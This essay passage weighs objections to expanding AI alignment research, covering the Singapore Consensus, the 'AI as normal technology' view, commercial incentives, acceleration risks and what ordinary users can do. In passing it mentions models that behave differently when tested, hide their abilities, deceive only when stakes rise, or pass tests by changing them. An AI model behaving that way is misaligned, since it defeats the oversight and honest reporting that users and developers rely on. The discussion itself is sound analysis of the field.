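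The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew on a much wider group of more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes and universities. Stuart Russell was on its steering committee. Singapore's government convened the group in May to encourage investment in safety research, so almost anyone who took part would have supported more of it. The topics they chose are better evidence. The most urgent included tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

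They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. If a company doesn't use a known precaution, an additional researcher can do little about it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would give catastrophe a much lower probability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to appear because people and organisations had to change before they could make full use of them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would leave time to find and correct faults.

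They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that misreads its instructions. A system has to work well on lesser decisions before a company trusts it with important ones, and one that takes orders too literally would fail at that stage. They would rely mainly on defences around the model, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. For misuse, they argue that the model is often the wrong place for a defence because it lacks context. For example, a model that helps write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster.

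Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about trust works well for systems that fail openly, but less well for a system that behaves on small tasks and misbehaves when the stakes rise, because its early record would look clean. They regard deception by models as a real engineering problem that developers should keep working on, but not as a reason to expect catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends on whether developers finish that work in time.

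The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the disagreement. It began during a company's internal evaluation, so defences that customers add at deployment would not have stopped it. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that it was a failure of containment and monitoring, which are the defences they recommend. The speed of adoption is harder for them to explain. According to the Singapore Consensus, revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year. But buying access to a model is a much smaller step than reorganising a business around it.

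The two sides would fund some of the same work. Monitoring agents was among the highest-rated areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want it as a defence. They would disagree more about research that would be useful only if AI becomes far more capable than people.

### Present harms and commercial incentives

Some critics think the effort should go to harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and fraud. They can find support among risk specialists. Saeri and colleagues report that the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 stayed above 10 per cent for five risks, even with practical efforts to reduce it. The five included inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the centralisation of power, but not misalignment.

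A defender of alignment research can answer that technical researchers can't necessarily reduce a risk just because it is large. In a comment that MIT published, one of the panel's experts described the centralisation of power as hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone". An interpretability specialist may also have little to offer on unemployment. This is a good answer for the specialist but a weaker one for a government or a foundation, which can pay economists instead.

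Others expect the market to solve the problem, because nobody will buy an AI system that can't be trusted. Some evidence supports this. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) cites a survey in which Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use, ahead of OpenAI with 25 per cent and Google with 20. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. Even if the figures are right, companies may have chosen Anthropic because its models were good at coding.

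Customers also reward only the reliability they can see. They will leave a supplier whose agent deletes their files, but they can't penalise one whose model hides its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues note that if stronger models face stricter rules, developers can have a reason to understate a model's abilities, and that this may lead them to invest too little in detecting hidden ones. Hiring is also shifting towards customers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's.

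OpenAI doesn't seem to think companies can do all of the work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced a contribution to the British-led Alignment Project, while arguing that firms like itself are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders therefore have good reason to avoid problems that annoy paying customers, since companies will work on those anyway for commercial reasons.

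### Too early, or counterproductive?

Another objection is that alignment research is premature because researchers can't usefully study systems that don't exist yet. Some people now add that AI will soon do alignment research itself, so human effort now isn't worthwhile. Guests at the Summit on Existential Security disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a strategy or only a hope.

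Automation would make some research cheaper, but somebody would still have to judge whether the results were right. If the alignment of the system that produced them is in doubt, its own assurance is weak evidence. Developers already use AI to oversee other AI, and the Singapore Consensus warns that human operators may struggle to verify this arrangement. Researchers need to learn how to check such work now.

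Waiting also makes sense only if the field can grow quickly later. At McAleese's rate of 21 per cent a year, it doubles about every 3.6 years. If AGI arrived in 2033, the median guest's answer at the summit, the field would have time for fewer than two doublings. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s can reasonably be more patient.

The most damaging objection, if correct, is that alignment research makes AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. The training that turned text predictors into helpful assistants was alignment work, and it also created a product that attracted enormous investment. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the argument that the alignment community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes a similar case against people who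 scaled up language models in the name of safety, though its author says it is not a balanced analysis. One of the specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers build them.

Very little acceleration of AI development would cancel the benefit. In the invented example, expanding the field cut the probability of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1.98 per cent. If the same research made powerful systems arrive sooner and so raised the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points, it would do net harm.

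The objection applies to some topics much more than others. Making an agent follow instructions for longer also makes it more useful and easier to sell, while a test that detects deception adds much less to a product and may delay its release. The early history also doesn't show what effect another researcher would have now, when the companies already exist and have all the investment they need to keep going. A researcher who takes the objection seriously has reason to choose her topic carefully or work on policy instead, but not to think the problem is unimportant.

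### More research without more researchers everywhere

Even if the field is too small, most practitioners don't need to join it. Doubling the 600 technical staff McAleese counts would take another 600 people, or about 3 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey.

To show that a particular engineer should switch, you would have to show that she would be good at the research, that she wouldn't just replace someone equally good, and that her current work matters less. The second condition is easy to overlook. Some safety fellowships receive thousands of applications per intake, so an average applicant may add nothing by applying. Some guests at the summit thought experienced managers who could start and run a new research group were especially scarce, so such a manager might add a great deal.

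The insurance engineer can therefore believe that alignment deserves far more effort and still stay in her job. It would be harder for her to justify ignoring the things she could easily do at her desk.

### What a daily user can do

She can report failures. In the earlier example, a fault that occurred once in 100,000 tasks happened 125,000 times a year among a million users. If users reported one case in a hundred, the developer would get 1,250 examples a year. Reports are most valuable when the failure wasn't obvious. If she finds that her agent passed its tests by changing them, she may be the only person who knows, because OpenAI searches for conversations that upset the user and would probably miss this one. A useful report says what she asked for, what the agent said it did and what it actually did.

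She can also give some weight to safety when two tools are about equally good. A system card that gives rates of cheating is more informative than a company's general reputation. The number of safety articles a company publishes is a poor guide. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on this measure, but cautioned that a paper in DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on another company's website.

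One subscription won't change how an AI company trains its models, but large customers have more influence. Before her employer renews a contract for several thousand licences, she could ask its purchasing team to find out how often the model cheats on tasks it can't do, and whether anyone outside the AI company has checked.
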